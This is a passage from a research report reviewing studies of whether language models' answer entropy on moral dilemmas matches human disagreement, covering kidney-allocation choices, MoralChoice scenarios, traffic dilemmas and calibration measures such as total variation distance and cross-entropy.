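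In one of these cases, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, was underweight, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and had one elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, had waited three years, was obese, could work 40 hours a week and had no dependents. The answers split 53% to 47%, but when participants answered the case repeatedly, each gave their own more common answer 86% of the time on average. On three clear cases, that average was at least 99%.

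The 53/47 split has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. If every participant had divided their own answers 86/14, the average entropy within a person would be about 0.57 bits, leaving about 0.42 bits for differences between people. These figures are rough because of two errors that work in opposite directions. People varied in how consistent they were, which makes the true average within a person lower. But the measure also overstates consistency, because it counts whichever choice was more frequent, so someone who chose at random 20 times would still appear about 59% consistent. Even so, the near-even split clearly reflected both hesitation within people and stable differences between them.

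Participants changed their answers more often on cases that they found more difficult or that took them longer, and the link with difficulty was stronger. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the same people were almost perfectly consistent on the clear cases. But a passing mood can change a person's answer more easily when they only slightly prefer it, just as a change of wording does for models in Huang's experiments. Inconsistency therefore shows that someone's preference is slight, and the difficulty ratings are needed to show that they also found the choice hard.

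MacAskill and colleagues think that moral uncertainty is the norm, partly because ethical disagreement is so widespread. Their argument is more plausible as a claim about how sure people should be than about how sure they are. Someone who is certain about capital punishment may have reason to be less certain after learning that equally informed people disagree. That reason is stronger if those people reached their views independently, and weaker if they relied on different facts or read the question differently.

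### Indecision about kidneys

Surveys usually force people to choose, which hides indecision. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 15 choices between kidney patients to two groups. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also answer that a coin flip should decide. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

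If people flipped a coin only when the patients seemed equally deserving, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient should reproduce the answers of the group that had to choose. This method gives the more popular patients 77% of the vote, but they got 83% in the group that had to choose. Leaving out the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of counting. If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose, so many of them had a leaning but would still have preferred not to decide.

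McElfresh and colleagues describe three kinds of reason for indecision. The options may be nearly equal. They may both be very bad, or both very good, so that choosing either is unpleasant. Or each may be better in some respect, so that the person faces a conflict. In their mathematical models, a person gives a score to each patient and to the coin flip, and the probability of response $r$ is

$$p(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} ,$$

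where $S_0$ is the score for the coin flip and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scores for the patients.

Suppose patient 1 is younger, which counts for 2 units in her favour, and patient 2 has more dependents, which counts for 1 unit in his. Let the coin flip score 0. In the model for near-equal options, each patient's score is their total value minus the other patient's, so the scores are 1 and −1, and the probability of a coin flip is 24%. In the model for conflict, each patient's score comes from the comparison in which that patient does worst, so the scores are −1 and −2, and the probability of a coin flip rises to 67%. The second model represents a person who dislikes overriding any consideration and is therefore much less willing to choose between the same two patients.

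The suicide case may produce indecision for several of these reasons, since both options are bad and each has something in its favour. The ratio between the probabilities of the two answer letters doesn't show any of these reasons. A probability of 50% on each letter doesn't count as abstaining either, because abstaining wasn't one of the options.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models the option to abstain. It tested nine post-trained models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, all since overtaken by newer models. In the first test, which didn't offer that option, the models had to choose a patient in 14 kidney cases from the earlier human research, 60 times each. People picked the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, while each model picked the patient it chose less often in only 0.2% to 6.2% of answers, depending on the model.

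That comparison is between one model and a crowd, and much of the variation in the crowd's answers is disagreement between people. Boerstler and colleagues found that a single person is also fairly consistent. The researchers tested indecision better by adding the option to flip a coin, since a person who chooses it is expressing their own indecision. People used it across most of the cases, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most, though still much less than people. The models also rarely abstained when the researchers replaced the coin flip with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information.

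Some of the models' decisive answers also depended on which patient was described first. When the researchers described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference changed in about 5 of the 14 cases, and GPT-4o's changed in one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's never changed.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on decisions by 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training and 10 for testing. None of the four had flipped a coin before this training. Afterwards they did so often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. The researchers call the models "base models" before this step, but they mean only that they had not yet fine-tuned the models themselves. The study therefore doesn't show how indecisive a model is when it has only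 learned to predict text.

### Measuring whether a model's spread matches people's

The fine-tuned models came closer to the human rate of indecision but did not learn which cases left people undecided. The same can happen with answer probabilities, so researchers use several measures to compare them with human votes.

One measure is the correlation across cases between the model's entropy and the human entropy, which is high if the model's answers are more evenly spread where people disagree more. Researchers usually compute it on ranks (Spearman's correlation), so the sizes of the two entropies don't have to match.

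Another is the distance between the two distributions. Baan and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability $f_c(x)$ and the share of people $\pi_c(x)$ for each answer $c$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c \left| f_c(x) - \pi_c(x) \right| .$$

If a model gives "wrong" 80% and people split 50/50, the distance is 0.30.

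They also define the entropy calibration error, which is the model's entropy minus the human entropy:

$$\mathrm{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\pi(x)) .$$

It is positive if the model's answers are more evenly spread than people's.

These measures can give completely different results. Suppose the shares of people who answer "wrong" in four cases are 50%, 50%, 95% and 95%. The entropy of their answers, averaged over the four cases, is 0.64 bits. The table compares three imaginary models with these people.

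| Model's probability of "wrong" in the four cases | Average entropy | Correlation of entropies | Average size of entropy error | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 95%, 50%, 95% | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 50%, 50%, 5%, 5% | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 80%, 80%, 99%, 99% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The model in the top row matches the average human entropy exactly, but its entropy is unrelated to where people disagree. Its entropy errors are −0.71 bits on one case and +0.71 on another, so they cancel in a signed average. The model in the middle row matches human entropy on every case but gives the opposite verdict from people on both clear cases. The model in the bottom row is too confident throughout, but it has the smallest distance, and its entropy is higher where people disagree more. The correlation is the most relevant measure of whether spread tracks disagreement, but researchers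 also need the distance to detect reversed verdicts.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They had four post-trained models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments and sampled 40 answers per comment from each model. Qwen3-8B's answers were closest to the human distribution, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (another measure of distance, from 0 to 1) of 0.45, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 for the others. But its entropy correlated with human entropy at only 0.24, hardly better than the 0.20 to 0.23 of the other three. RoBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned on labels from the same collection, reached a correlation of 0.47.

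Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration to truth, fails when people disagree. It groups answers by the model's confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. On contested items, researchers often treat the majority verdict as correct. Suppose people split 70/30 on every case in a set, and a model assigns a probability of 70% to the majority answer each time. The model is counted as correct on every case with only 70% confidence, so its calibration error is 0.30, even though its probabilities match the human votes exactly.

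Baan and colleagues showed this on part of ChaosNLI. A hypothetical classifier that copied the human votes had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a RoBERTa model they had fine-tuned for the task. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that evens out or sharpens all of a model's probabilities, reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction removed some of the worst mismatches but made some of the good matches worse.

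All these comparisons depend on knowing how people divide, but most datasets have only a few annotators per item. Suppose 70% of a population would call an act wrong, a split with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Three people drawn at random will all agree 37% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits. Otherwise they will split two to one, which gives 0.92 bits.

Noise of this size limits how well even a perfect model can score. If half the items in a dataset truly split 50/50 and the other half 95/5, and three people label each one, a model that predicted every item's true split would have a correlation of only 0.61 with the entropy of the labels. A correlation of 0.5 on such data would be close to the maximum, while the same figure with 100 annotators would leave much more room for improvement. The problem is already smaller with 20 votes. When Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes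 at random and compared them with the full set, the mismatches were far smaller than RoBERTa's.

Adding annotators doesn't solve every problem. Baan and colleagues note that one set of votes may combine several groups, in which case the overall shares may not describe any of them. For example, votes split 50/50 if two equally sized groups are each unanimous but choose opposite answers, and also if each group is evenly divided.

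### Disagreement about the moral content of a text

Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied how much of the disagreement in moral datasets comes from the text itself. They used three English collections, each with about 9,000 to 34,000 items: tweets about controversial topics, Reddit posts, and short arguments. In the tweets and posts, annotators marked which moral foundations a text expressed. These are broad moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. In the arguments, they marked human values, such as being polite or honest.

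The annotators labelled moral content and did not judge whether an act was right or wrong. One tweet said that a leader needs humility and compassion, and that someone should remind Donald Trump of this. Two annotators thought it was about care and one thought it was about fairness. They could agree or disagree about the label whether or not they had the same opinion of Trump.

Falk and Lapesa measured disagreement as the average entropy of the annotators' yes/no decisions on each label. They tried to predict it from four groups of text properties: complexity, such as the number of sentences and how abstract the words are; emotional tone; the use of names and morally loaded words; and irony, sarcasm and storytelling. Together, these properties explained 2.9% of the variance in disagreement on the arguments, 9.7% on the Reddit posts and 18.0% on the tweets.

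Complexity was the strongest predictor in all three collections, accounting for 2.0, 4.0 and 10.5 percentage points respectively. Texts with more sentences, for instance, had more disagreement. Irony was associated with more disagreement about moral foundations, and storytelling with less, perhaps because a story makes the moral easier to identify. Some effects changed direction between collections. For example, names of people and places were associated with agreement on Twitter but with disagreement on Reddit.

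Most of the variance therefore remained unexplained. Ambiguity could still explain some of it, because the features are surface measures that don't detect whether a sentence such as the one about Dana and the wallet has two readings. Each item also had only three to five annotators, so part of the variance is noise that no property of the text could predict. In the example with three annotators above, even a perfect predictor would explain only 37% of the variance. The datasets also lacked information about the annotators' backgrounds and values, which Falk and Lapesa expect to matter a great deal.

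They then asked whether models are uncertain about the same texts as people are. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, which had first learned to fill in missing words, and Flan-T5, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Neither is a base model as this report defines the term, and both were fine-tuned on people's labels for similar texts. The correlations between model entropy and human entropy depended heavily on what they used as the correct answer in training.

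| Model and training target | Arguments | Reddit posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, majority label | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa, share of annotators who chose each label | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Flan-T5, majority label | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Flan-T5, each annotator's labels as separate examples | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Flan-T5, number of annotators who agreed | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

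RoBERTa did best in every collection when it learned the shares directly. But it also did fairly well on tweets when the researchers trained five copies separately on only the majority labels and averaged them. So a model can pick up some information about where people disagree without seeing the disagreement. Showing Flan-T5 the annotators' labels one at a time produced almost no correlation on the tweets and posts.

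In the Reddit results, the Flan-T5 model that predicted the number of agreeing annotators resembles the imaginary model in the top row of the earlier table. Its average entropy error was almost perfect at 0.002, but its correlation with human entropy was only 0.20. The sign of such errors needs checking when comparing papers, because Falk and Lapesa describe a positive value as overconfidence, whereas in the formula that Baan and colleagues give, it means the model's probabilities are too spread out.

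The same kinds of text features often explained more of the variance in the models' entropy than in people's. On the arguments, they explained between 5% and 17% for the models and about 3% for people. On the Reddit posts, they explained more for three of the five models than for people. On the tweets, no model exceeded the 18.0% for people, although two came within half a percentage point of it. Part of the gap on the arguments may be due to measurement, because entropy is less noisy when calculated from 30 sampled answers or a set of probabilities than from three or four people's votes.

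The features mostly affected models and people in the same direction, but there were exceptions. People disagreed more about longer arguments, while the models trained on majority labels were more certain about them. A researcher who saw that such a model had high entropy on short arguments might think those arguments were morally difficult, even though people agreed more on them.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the labels that 13 prompted, rather than fine-tuned, language models gave to the same texts. Labels differed more between models on texts where human coders disagreed. For most models, labels on those texts also varied more across 64 variations of the prompt. This is what one would expect if wording changes matter most near a tie, as they did in Huang's moral dilemmas. Wording effects and human disagreement therefore tend to occur on the same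 items, so a correlation with human disagreement doesn't show that a model's spread is free of wording effects.

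## Whether probabilities are more evenly spread on contested dilemmas

If answer entropy reflects how contested a moral question is, it should be low where people agree and high where they disagree. Researchers have tested this on thousands of dilemmas, almost always with post-trained models. Early results fit this prediction, but newer models give one-sided answers to many dilemmas that split people nearly in half.

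### Clear and contested scenarios in MoralChoice

In MoralChoice (2023), the first large test, Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 post-trained models 687 clear scenarios, such as the pedestrian case, and 680 contested ones, such as the suicide case. The models ranged from Flan-T5-small, with 80 million parameters, to GPT-4. Some companies didn't give access to token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling. They asked about each scenario in six question forms, collected five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the contested ones, and counted how often each model chose each action.

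In the clear scenarios, most models gave a high probability to the action that annotators preferred, while most were close to an even split in the contested ones. Entropy was therefore higher in the contested scenarios, which were meant to be harder.

Six of the smallest models were uncertain even on the clear scenarios, as measured by total entropy. Three OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) were confident within each question form but changed their answers when the template or the order of the options changed. The other three, from Google and the BigScience project, answered much the same way in every form but were unsure in all of them. The researchers could tell the two groups apart only because they measured the average entropy within a form separately from the inconsistency between forms.

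Seven models had the opposite problem and gave fairly decisive answers to the contested scenarios. These were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, text-davinci-003, two Claude models, Google's PaLM 2 and Flan-T5-xl. The entropy of their answers averaged about 0.7 bits, roughly that of an 80/20 split. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models also tended to favour the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four put the probability of refusing at 75% or more in the suicide case, so their entropy there was at most 0.81 bits.

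Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences made these models decisive. The open-source models in the survey were fine-tuned only to follow instructions on academic tasks, and most of them stayed closer to an even split on the contested scenarios. They are the closest in the survey to base models, but unlike base models, they had been trained to answer questions in a fixed format.

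In some clear scenarios, some models decisively favored the action that people did not prefer. At least seven of the 28 models gave a probability of 75% or more to faking a foul in basketball, and at least seven did the same for dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck.

### What else differed between the two sets

The MoralChoice result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the clear and contested scenarios differ in more than difficulty. GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, each with one good action and one that breaks a moral rule, and three annotators checked that one action was clearly preferable. The researchers wrote 100 contested scenarios by hand, had text-davinci-003 generate more from those examples, and removed duplicates and incoherent results. Nobody measured how much people disagree about the contested scenarios, so a scenario counts as contested even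 if 95% of people would make the same choice.

Many of the contested scenarios also have an option that a cautious respondent could pick without much thought. Scherrer and colleagues had three annotators label which actions break a rule. A later tally of those labels shows that in 544 of the 680 contested scenarios, exactly one action breaks the rule the scenario was written to test. A model that only avoids breaking rules would answer most of them firmly, including the suicide case.

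The researchers' treatment of missing answers adds entropy, because they recorded a 50/50 split for any question form in which a model gave no valid answer to a scenario. Suppose a model refuses to assist in suicide in every valid answer, but gives no valid answer to either version of one template. Two of the six forms then count as 50/50, and the probability of refusing drops from 100% to 83%. The entropy rises from 0 to 0.65 bits, although the model never chose to assist. If models decline contested questions more often than clear ones, this rule inflates the difference in entropy that the researchers were looking for.

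The number of samples has a smaller effect in the same direction, because entropy estimated from a few answers tends to be too low. If a model's true split is 50/50, the expected estimate within one question form is about 0.83 bits from five answers and 0.92 bits from ten. The clear scenarios had five answers per form, so they would look slightly more certain even if nothing else differed. This 0.09-bit gap can't explain a change from near-certainty to an even split, but it could matter for models whose entropy differs only slightly between the two sets.

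### Newer models on the same dilemmas

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 instruction-tuned models 302 of the contested MoralChoice scenarios, each with exactly one action that breaks the relevant rule. They used the same six question forms and sampled 60 answers per scenario. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

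Most of these models' probabilities were concentrated near 0 and 1, though older models such as Llama 2 7B Chat had many more in between. On a typical scenario, 19 of the 22 models favoured the action that follows the rule, and for most developers the newer models favoured it more strongly.

An average over scenarios can hide how evenly a model's probabilities are spread within each one. On 108 of the scenarios, the two largest DeepSeek models gave the rule-breaking action a probability between 40% and 60% in only 6.5% of cases. Their average probability was still 43%, because they gave the action a high probability in some scenarios and a low probability in others. A study of moral uncertainty therefore has to calculate entropy for each scenario before averaging.

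Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw one of four versions of each scenario, so about 33 people judged each version. In the original version, people split between 30/70 and 70/30 on 12 of the 20 scenarios. The GPT models and the Claude 4.5 models were that evenly split on at most four. Post-trained models were also far more decisive than people in the kidney cases that Dickerson and colleagues studied.

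Three older or smaller models matched the human rate of near-even splits. Claude 3 Haiku was within the 30–70% range on 10 scenarios, and Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct were within it on between 10 and 13. Sauter and Schirmer interpret Claude 3 Haiku's spread as mirroring human hesitation but attribute the other two models' spread to noise, because Claude 3 Haiku agreed with people more often on whether each scenario favoured one action, the other, or was close to even. But it agreed on nine of the 20 scenarios, compared with six for Llama 2 and seven for Mistral, and a difference of two or three scenarios is too small to support such different explanations.

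Some of the spread in Llama 2 7B Chat's answers could come from refusals rather than uncertainty. The model gave far more refusals and invalid answers than the others, and Sauter and Schirmer kept the rule that a form without a valid answer counts as 50/50.

They also calculated the cross-entropy between the human shares and the model's probabilities. If $\pi_c$ is the share of people who choose action $c$ and $f_c$ is the model's probability for it, the cross-entropy is

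$$\mathrm{CE} = -\sum_c \pi_c \log f_c .$$

Lower scores are better. A model that always answers 50/50 scores $\log 2$ regardless of how people's answers are split, which is 0.693 nats with natural logarithms or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. This score is a useful benchmark because such a model has learned nothing about the dilemmas.

The 22 models' cross-entropy scores ranged from 0.743 to 3.928. Sauter and Schirmer don't state which logarithm they used. With the natural logarithm, all 22 models did worse than a constant 50/50 answer. With base 2, 15 did worse, including every GPT model and both Claude 4.5 models. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and a 50/50 answer is hard to beat when people are almost evenly divided. So these scores mainly show that the decisive models were far too certain about how people would choose.

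Sauter and Schirmer don't report the correlation between model entropy and human entropy across the 20 scenarios, so it's unclear whether the models were less certain on the scenarios where people disagreed most.

### When a morally relevant detail changes

Sauter and Schirmer's study mainly tested how models respond when a scenario gains a detail that often changes people's judgments. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages from a gang is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers spelled out the benefits of killing him, described the hostages' terrified screams, or replaced the hostages with "your family". Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People's judgments shifted by a similar amount, but family ties affected people most, while spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models.

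Shifts of this size are too small for an unstated detail to explain an even split. Suppose a model assigns killing the leader a probability of 35% if the hostages are strangers and 50% if they are family, and weights the two cases equally when the text leaves this out. The overall probability is then 42.5%, which gives an entropy of 0.98 bits. Learning who the hostages are would reduce that by only 0.02 bits on average.

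Individual scenarios can differ greatly from the average. In one about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm, some models never chose the rule-breaking action in the original version but always chose it once the text spelled out the consequences. If a description left such a detail open and the model treated both possibilities as equally likely, that ambiguity alone could account for the full bit of entropy.

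In the suicide case, by contrast, the models seem nearly certain. When the text emphasised a dying person's agony, people became more willing to help, but most of the models' answers hardly changed. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training overrides the emotional detail. If so, a model's near-certainty about assisted dying reflects a developer's policy and is weak evidence of how hard the choice is.

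It's also uncertain how much of the typical 5 to 15 point shift is a response to the moral content. Sauter and Schirmer didn't test the effect of adding morally irrelevant text. Shaw and colleagues did, with post-trained models, and measured average changes in verdict probabilities of about 6 to 48 percentage points. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because Shaw and colleagues averaged the size of each change, ignoring direction, while Sauter and Schirmer let increases and decreases cancel. The consistent direction of the shifts in the hostage-style scenarios is therefore better evidence of moral sensitivity than their size.

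### Confidence across types of traffic dilemma

Dilemmas about self-driving cars allow a finer measure of disagreement than sorting scenarios into clear and contested, because the Moral Machine, an online experiment, has measured how strongly people prefer each kind of outcome. People strongly prefer to save more lives, for instance, but are much more divided over whether the car should swerve or stay on course.

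Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tested 32 open models on 1,000 scenarios for each of nine such characteristics, including the number of lives, age and social status. They began the model's reply with the word "Case" and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Together, those two tokens had about 98% of the probability on average. Kwon and colleagues don't say whether the models were base or post-trained, but at least some, such as Vicuna, are chat models, and the prompts used a chat format, with a system message and the beginning of an assistant's reply.

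Confidence was measured as the squared difference between the two probabilities, so an 80/20 split scores 0.36 and an even split scores 0. Confidence varied more between models than between characteristics. Most Gemma models were confident about everything, while Llama models tended to be unsure about everything. Most models were about as confident when choosing between swerving and staying on course as when choosing between saving more lives and fewer, although people find the second choice much easier.

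This suggests that the spread of a model's answers depends mostly on the model and hardly at all on how contested the question is. The census survey found the same thing for base models. But a preference for one of the labels could also produce this pattern. A model that gives "1" a probability of 90% in every scenario has a confidence of 0.64 on all nine characteristics, whatever it has learned about right and wrong. This is a real possibility because the same kind of labels reversed the apparent preferences of Llama 2 7B Chat in Oh and Demberg's study. To rule it out, the researchers would have to present each scenario in both orders and measure confidence separately from the effect of the label.

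Kwon and colleagues also tried to make the models less certain by applying dropout while the models were answering. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's connections, here 5% or 10% of those in the attention layers, and developers normally use it only in training. The researchers then used the identity from the first section, with $Z$ as the scenario, to decompose the entropy of the model's answer averaged over all scenarios.

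With dropout, the total entropy and the mutual information rose, while the average entropy within a scenario hardly changed. At a dropout rate of 10%, the strength of preferences also moved closer to people's in 24 of the 32 models. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing a model's confidence can bring it closer to human moral judgment.

However, entropy within a scenario, which measures how unsure the model is about a particular dilemma, stayed the same. Higher mutual information means that the answers depended more on the scenario. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 90% in every scenario. Its total entropy is 0.47 bits, all of it within scenarios. If the model then gives "1" 90% in half of the scenarios and 10% in the other half, the total rises to 1 bit and the mutual information to 0.53 bits, but the model is as confident about each dilemma as before. Dropout may have worked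 by weakening a fixed preference for one label. Kwon and colleagues found that the improvement largely persisted with the labels "Option A" and "Option B", but this doesn't rule out the explanation, since a model can have a fixed preference between those labels too.

### Comparisons with shares of human votes

A more direct test compares the model's probability with the share of people who gave each answer to the same question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) does this with two collections from the Scruples project. In Dilemmas, annotators chose the less ethical of two everyday actions. In Anecdotes, Reddit users judged who was in the wrong in a longer story, and the researchers reduced the users' verdicts to right or wrong. The table gives the cross-entropy of three post-trained models before and after fine-tuning on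 human answers.

| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Whether the models beat a constant 50/50 answer depends on the unit of their scores, which Senthilkumar and colleagues don't give. Machine learning software normally uses natural logarithms, in which case a 50/50 answer scores 0.693. All three models did worse than that on Dilemmas before fine-tuning, and only the Llama model did better afterwards. GPT-4o, which wasn't fine-tuned, did slightly better at 0.669. If the scores are in bits, a 50/50 answer scores 1 and every model beat it.

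The study has other inconsistencies. The Llama model is version 3.1 in the text but version 3 in the tables. The fine-tuned Mistral model's score on Dilemmas is 0.6699 in the text but 0.6999 in the table, which matters because only the first is below 0.693. The table is probably right, since it also reports a 1.26% improvement from 0.7088, which gives 0.6999.

A cross-entropy near 0.69 nats, the value for an even split, doesn't mean that a model's answers were close to even. In one dilemma, the choice was between posting amateur work on a piano forum and being angry with a boyfriend for his lack of trust. About 80% of annotators thought the anger was less ethical. Mistral put a 95% probability on the piano post being less ethical, Zephyr 98% and Llama 75%, while the GPT model put 99.8% on the anger. Mistral's cross-entropy was 2.37 nats. The GPT model's answer matched the majority's, but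 its cross-entropy of 1.25 nats was also worse than an even split, because it gave almost no probability to the answer that about 20% of annotators chose.

The prompt may have contributed to these mistakes. The model had to pick the less ethical of two actions by answering "yes" for the first or "no" for the second, so a general bias toward "yes" would count as a judgment against the piano post.

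Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, come closest to measuring how models' verdicts change as people disagree more. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, with an average of 32 human verdicts per dilemma. They asked ten post-trained models for as many verdicts as there were human ones, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from models and people. They calculated the models' shares by counting sampled replies rather than using token probabilities.

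The models' verdicts closely matched people's on dilemmas where at least 90% of people agreed. For the best GPT models, the average gap was 0.25 across all dilemmas and 0.34 on those where people were almost evenly divided. Russo and colleagues report that on these divided dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

Some of this increase would appear even in a model that always gives the majority verdict. Its gap would be 0.05 when people split 95/5 and 0.45 when they split 55/45. The increase therefore shows that the models were too decisive, not that they understood contested dilemmas less well.

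The average gap of 0.34 also means that the models divided their verdicts on at least some of these dilemmas, because a model that gives the same verdict every time must have a gap of at least 0.4 when people are split 60/40 or closer. If people were split exactly 50/50 and the gap were the same on every dilemma, the models' own split would be 84/16, with an entropy of 0.63 bits. Chance accounts for part of the gap, since two samples of 32 verdicts from the same even split would differ by about 0.10 on average. Post-trained models may well spread their answers more where people disagree, but far less than people do.

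The models and the people judged different texts, because GPT-4o mini rewrote each dilemma to make the forum harder for the models to recognise. Readers of the two versions gave similar answers to questions about the main facts, but the rewriting could still have removed details that divided opinion. The human verdicts also come from people who chose to comment, so the gap could partly reflect who those people are. Russo and colleagues tested this by having the models answer as forum members of various ages and genders, but this did no better than the best ordinary prompts.

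The models also gave less varied reasons than people did. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. The difference was largest on contested dilemmas, where people brought up more considerations and the models kept to their usual few. This may help explain the models' decisive verdicts, since a choice is easier when fewer considerations count for or against it. But the models generate these explanations alongside their verdicts, and the explanations don't necessarily reveal what produced the verdicts.

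### Disagreement between models

Pooling verdicts from several models reduced the average gap in the Reddit study to 0.22, smaller than any single model's. When models that are each nearly certain disagree with one another, their combined answers are more evenly spread than any one model's.

The strongest evidence that such disagreement follows human disagreement comes from a task without moral verdicts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students and 13 prompted models applied the same written rules to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They decided, for example, whether a text was about taxes or contained negative campaigning. Most or all of the models were post-trained, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude. The researchers measured disagreement between models as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that said yes. This measure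 is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.

In the seven studies where the students agreed more, disagreement between models averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. With 13 models, one dissenter gives a score of 0.14 and two give 0.26, so usually at most one model dissented when the students were unanimous, and a typical split was 11 to 2 when they were not. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

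The researchers also tested where the disagreement came from by rewriting the rules for one task to define the category better and cover mixed cases. Agreement between the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, although two small ones did worse with the longer rules. Much of the original disagreement must therefore have come from unclear instructions, which are a form of textual ambiguity in a broad sense, rather than from moral difficulty.

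This result supports using models to find unclear texts, but it doesn't show that a single model's answer entropy can identify them. If 11 models give one answer with probability 1 and two give the other with probability 1, their combined answers have an entropy of 0.62 bits, while each model's own entropy is 0. MoralChoice has a similar pattern on contested scenarios, where the most decisive commercial models agreed closely with one another but had correlations of at most 0.28 with the open-source models. The disagreement between those groups may reflect how developers trained the models, which may be unrelated to how people disagree about the scenarios.

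### The missing test of base models

No published study appears to have tested whether a base model's answer entropy on moral questions rises with human disagreement. Such a test would need base models, moral cases with known human vote shares, and the entropy of each model's answers to each case.

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to this question. They took 62 moral dilemmas from four cognitive science papers and asked 25 people whether the action in each was permissible. On 29 of the dilemmas, between 40% and 60% of people said yes. They compared the share of people who said yes or no on each dilemma with the probabilities that several models gave to those answers. One of the models was GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion parameters.

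GPT-2 XL couldn't distinguish permissible from impermissible actions on dilemmas where most people agreed. Its probability of "yes" was higher for a permissible action than for an impermissible one 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Its cross-entropy was 1.71, worse than that of a constant 50/50 answer, whether measured in nats or bits. Because the model failed on these clear cases, the spread of its probabilities on contested dilemmas is weak evidence about moral uncertainty. Nie and colleagues also don't report how its entropy differed between clear and contested dilemmas.

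On their main score, a model can appear to understand moral dilemmas just by splitting its answers evenly. The score counts a model as agreeing with people if both favour yes, both favour no, or both are between 40% and 60%. GPT-4 had the highest score on the moral dilemmas, at 41.9%. A model that answered 50/50 every time would agree with people on all 29 contested dilemmas and score 46.8%. A base model that spreads its answers evenly on every question, like those in the census survey, would therefore appear to match people better than GPT-4 did.

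One reason for the lack of base-model tests is the difficulty of getting base models to follow instructions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used only post-trained versions of Olmo 3, on the grounds that reliable evaluation requires a model that consistently follows instructions. This is a fair concern when the prompt tells the model to answer in a fixed format. But Grief-Albert and colleagues got informative answers about economic issues from the base versions of two Olmo 3 models by having them continue an interview, so the problem can be overcome.

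There is also some reason to expect base models to have relevant information. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the researchers could use this activity to distinguish language about each of five moral foundations, such as care and fairness. But a model could represent that a text is about fairness without representing how people would divide over it, and the study didn't examine answer probabilities on dilemmas.

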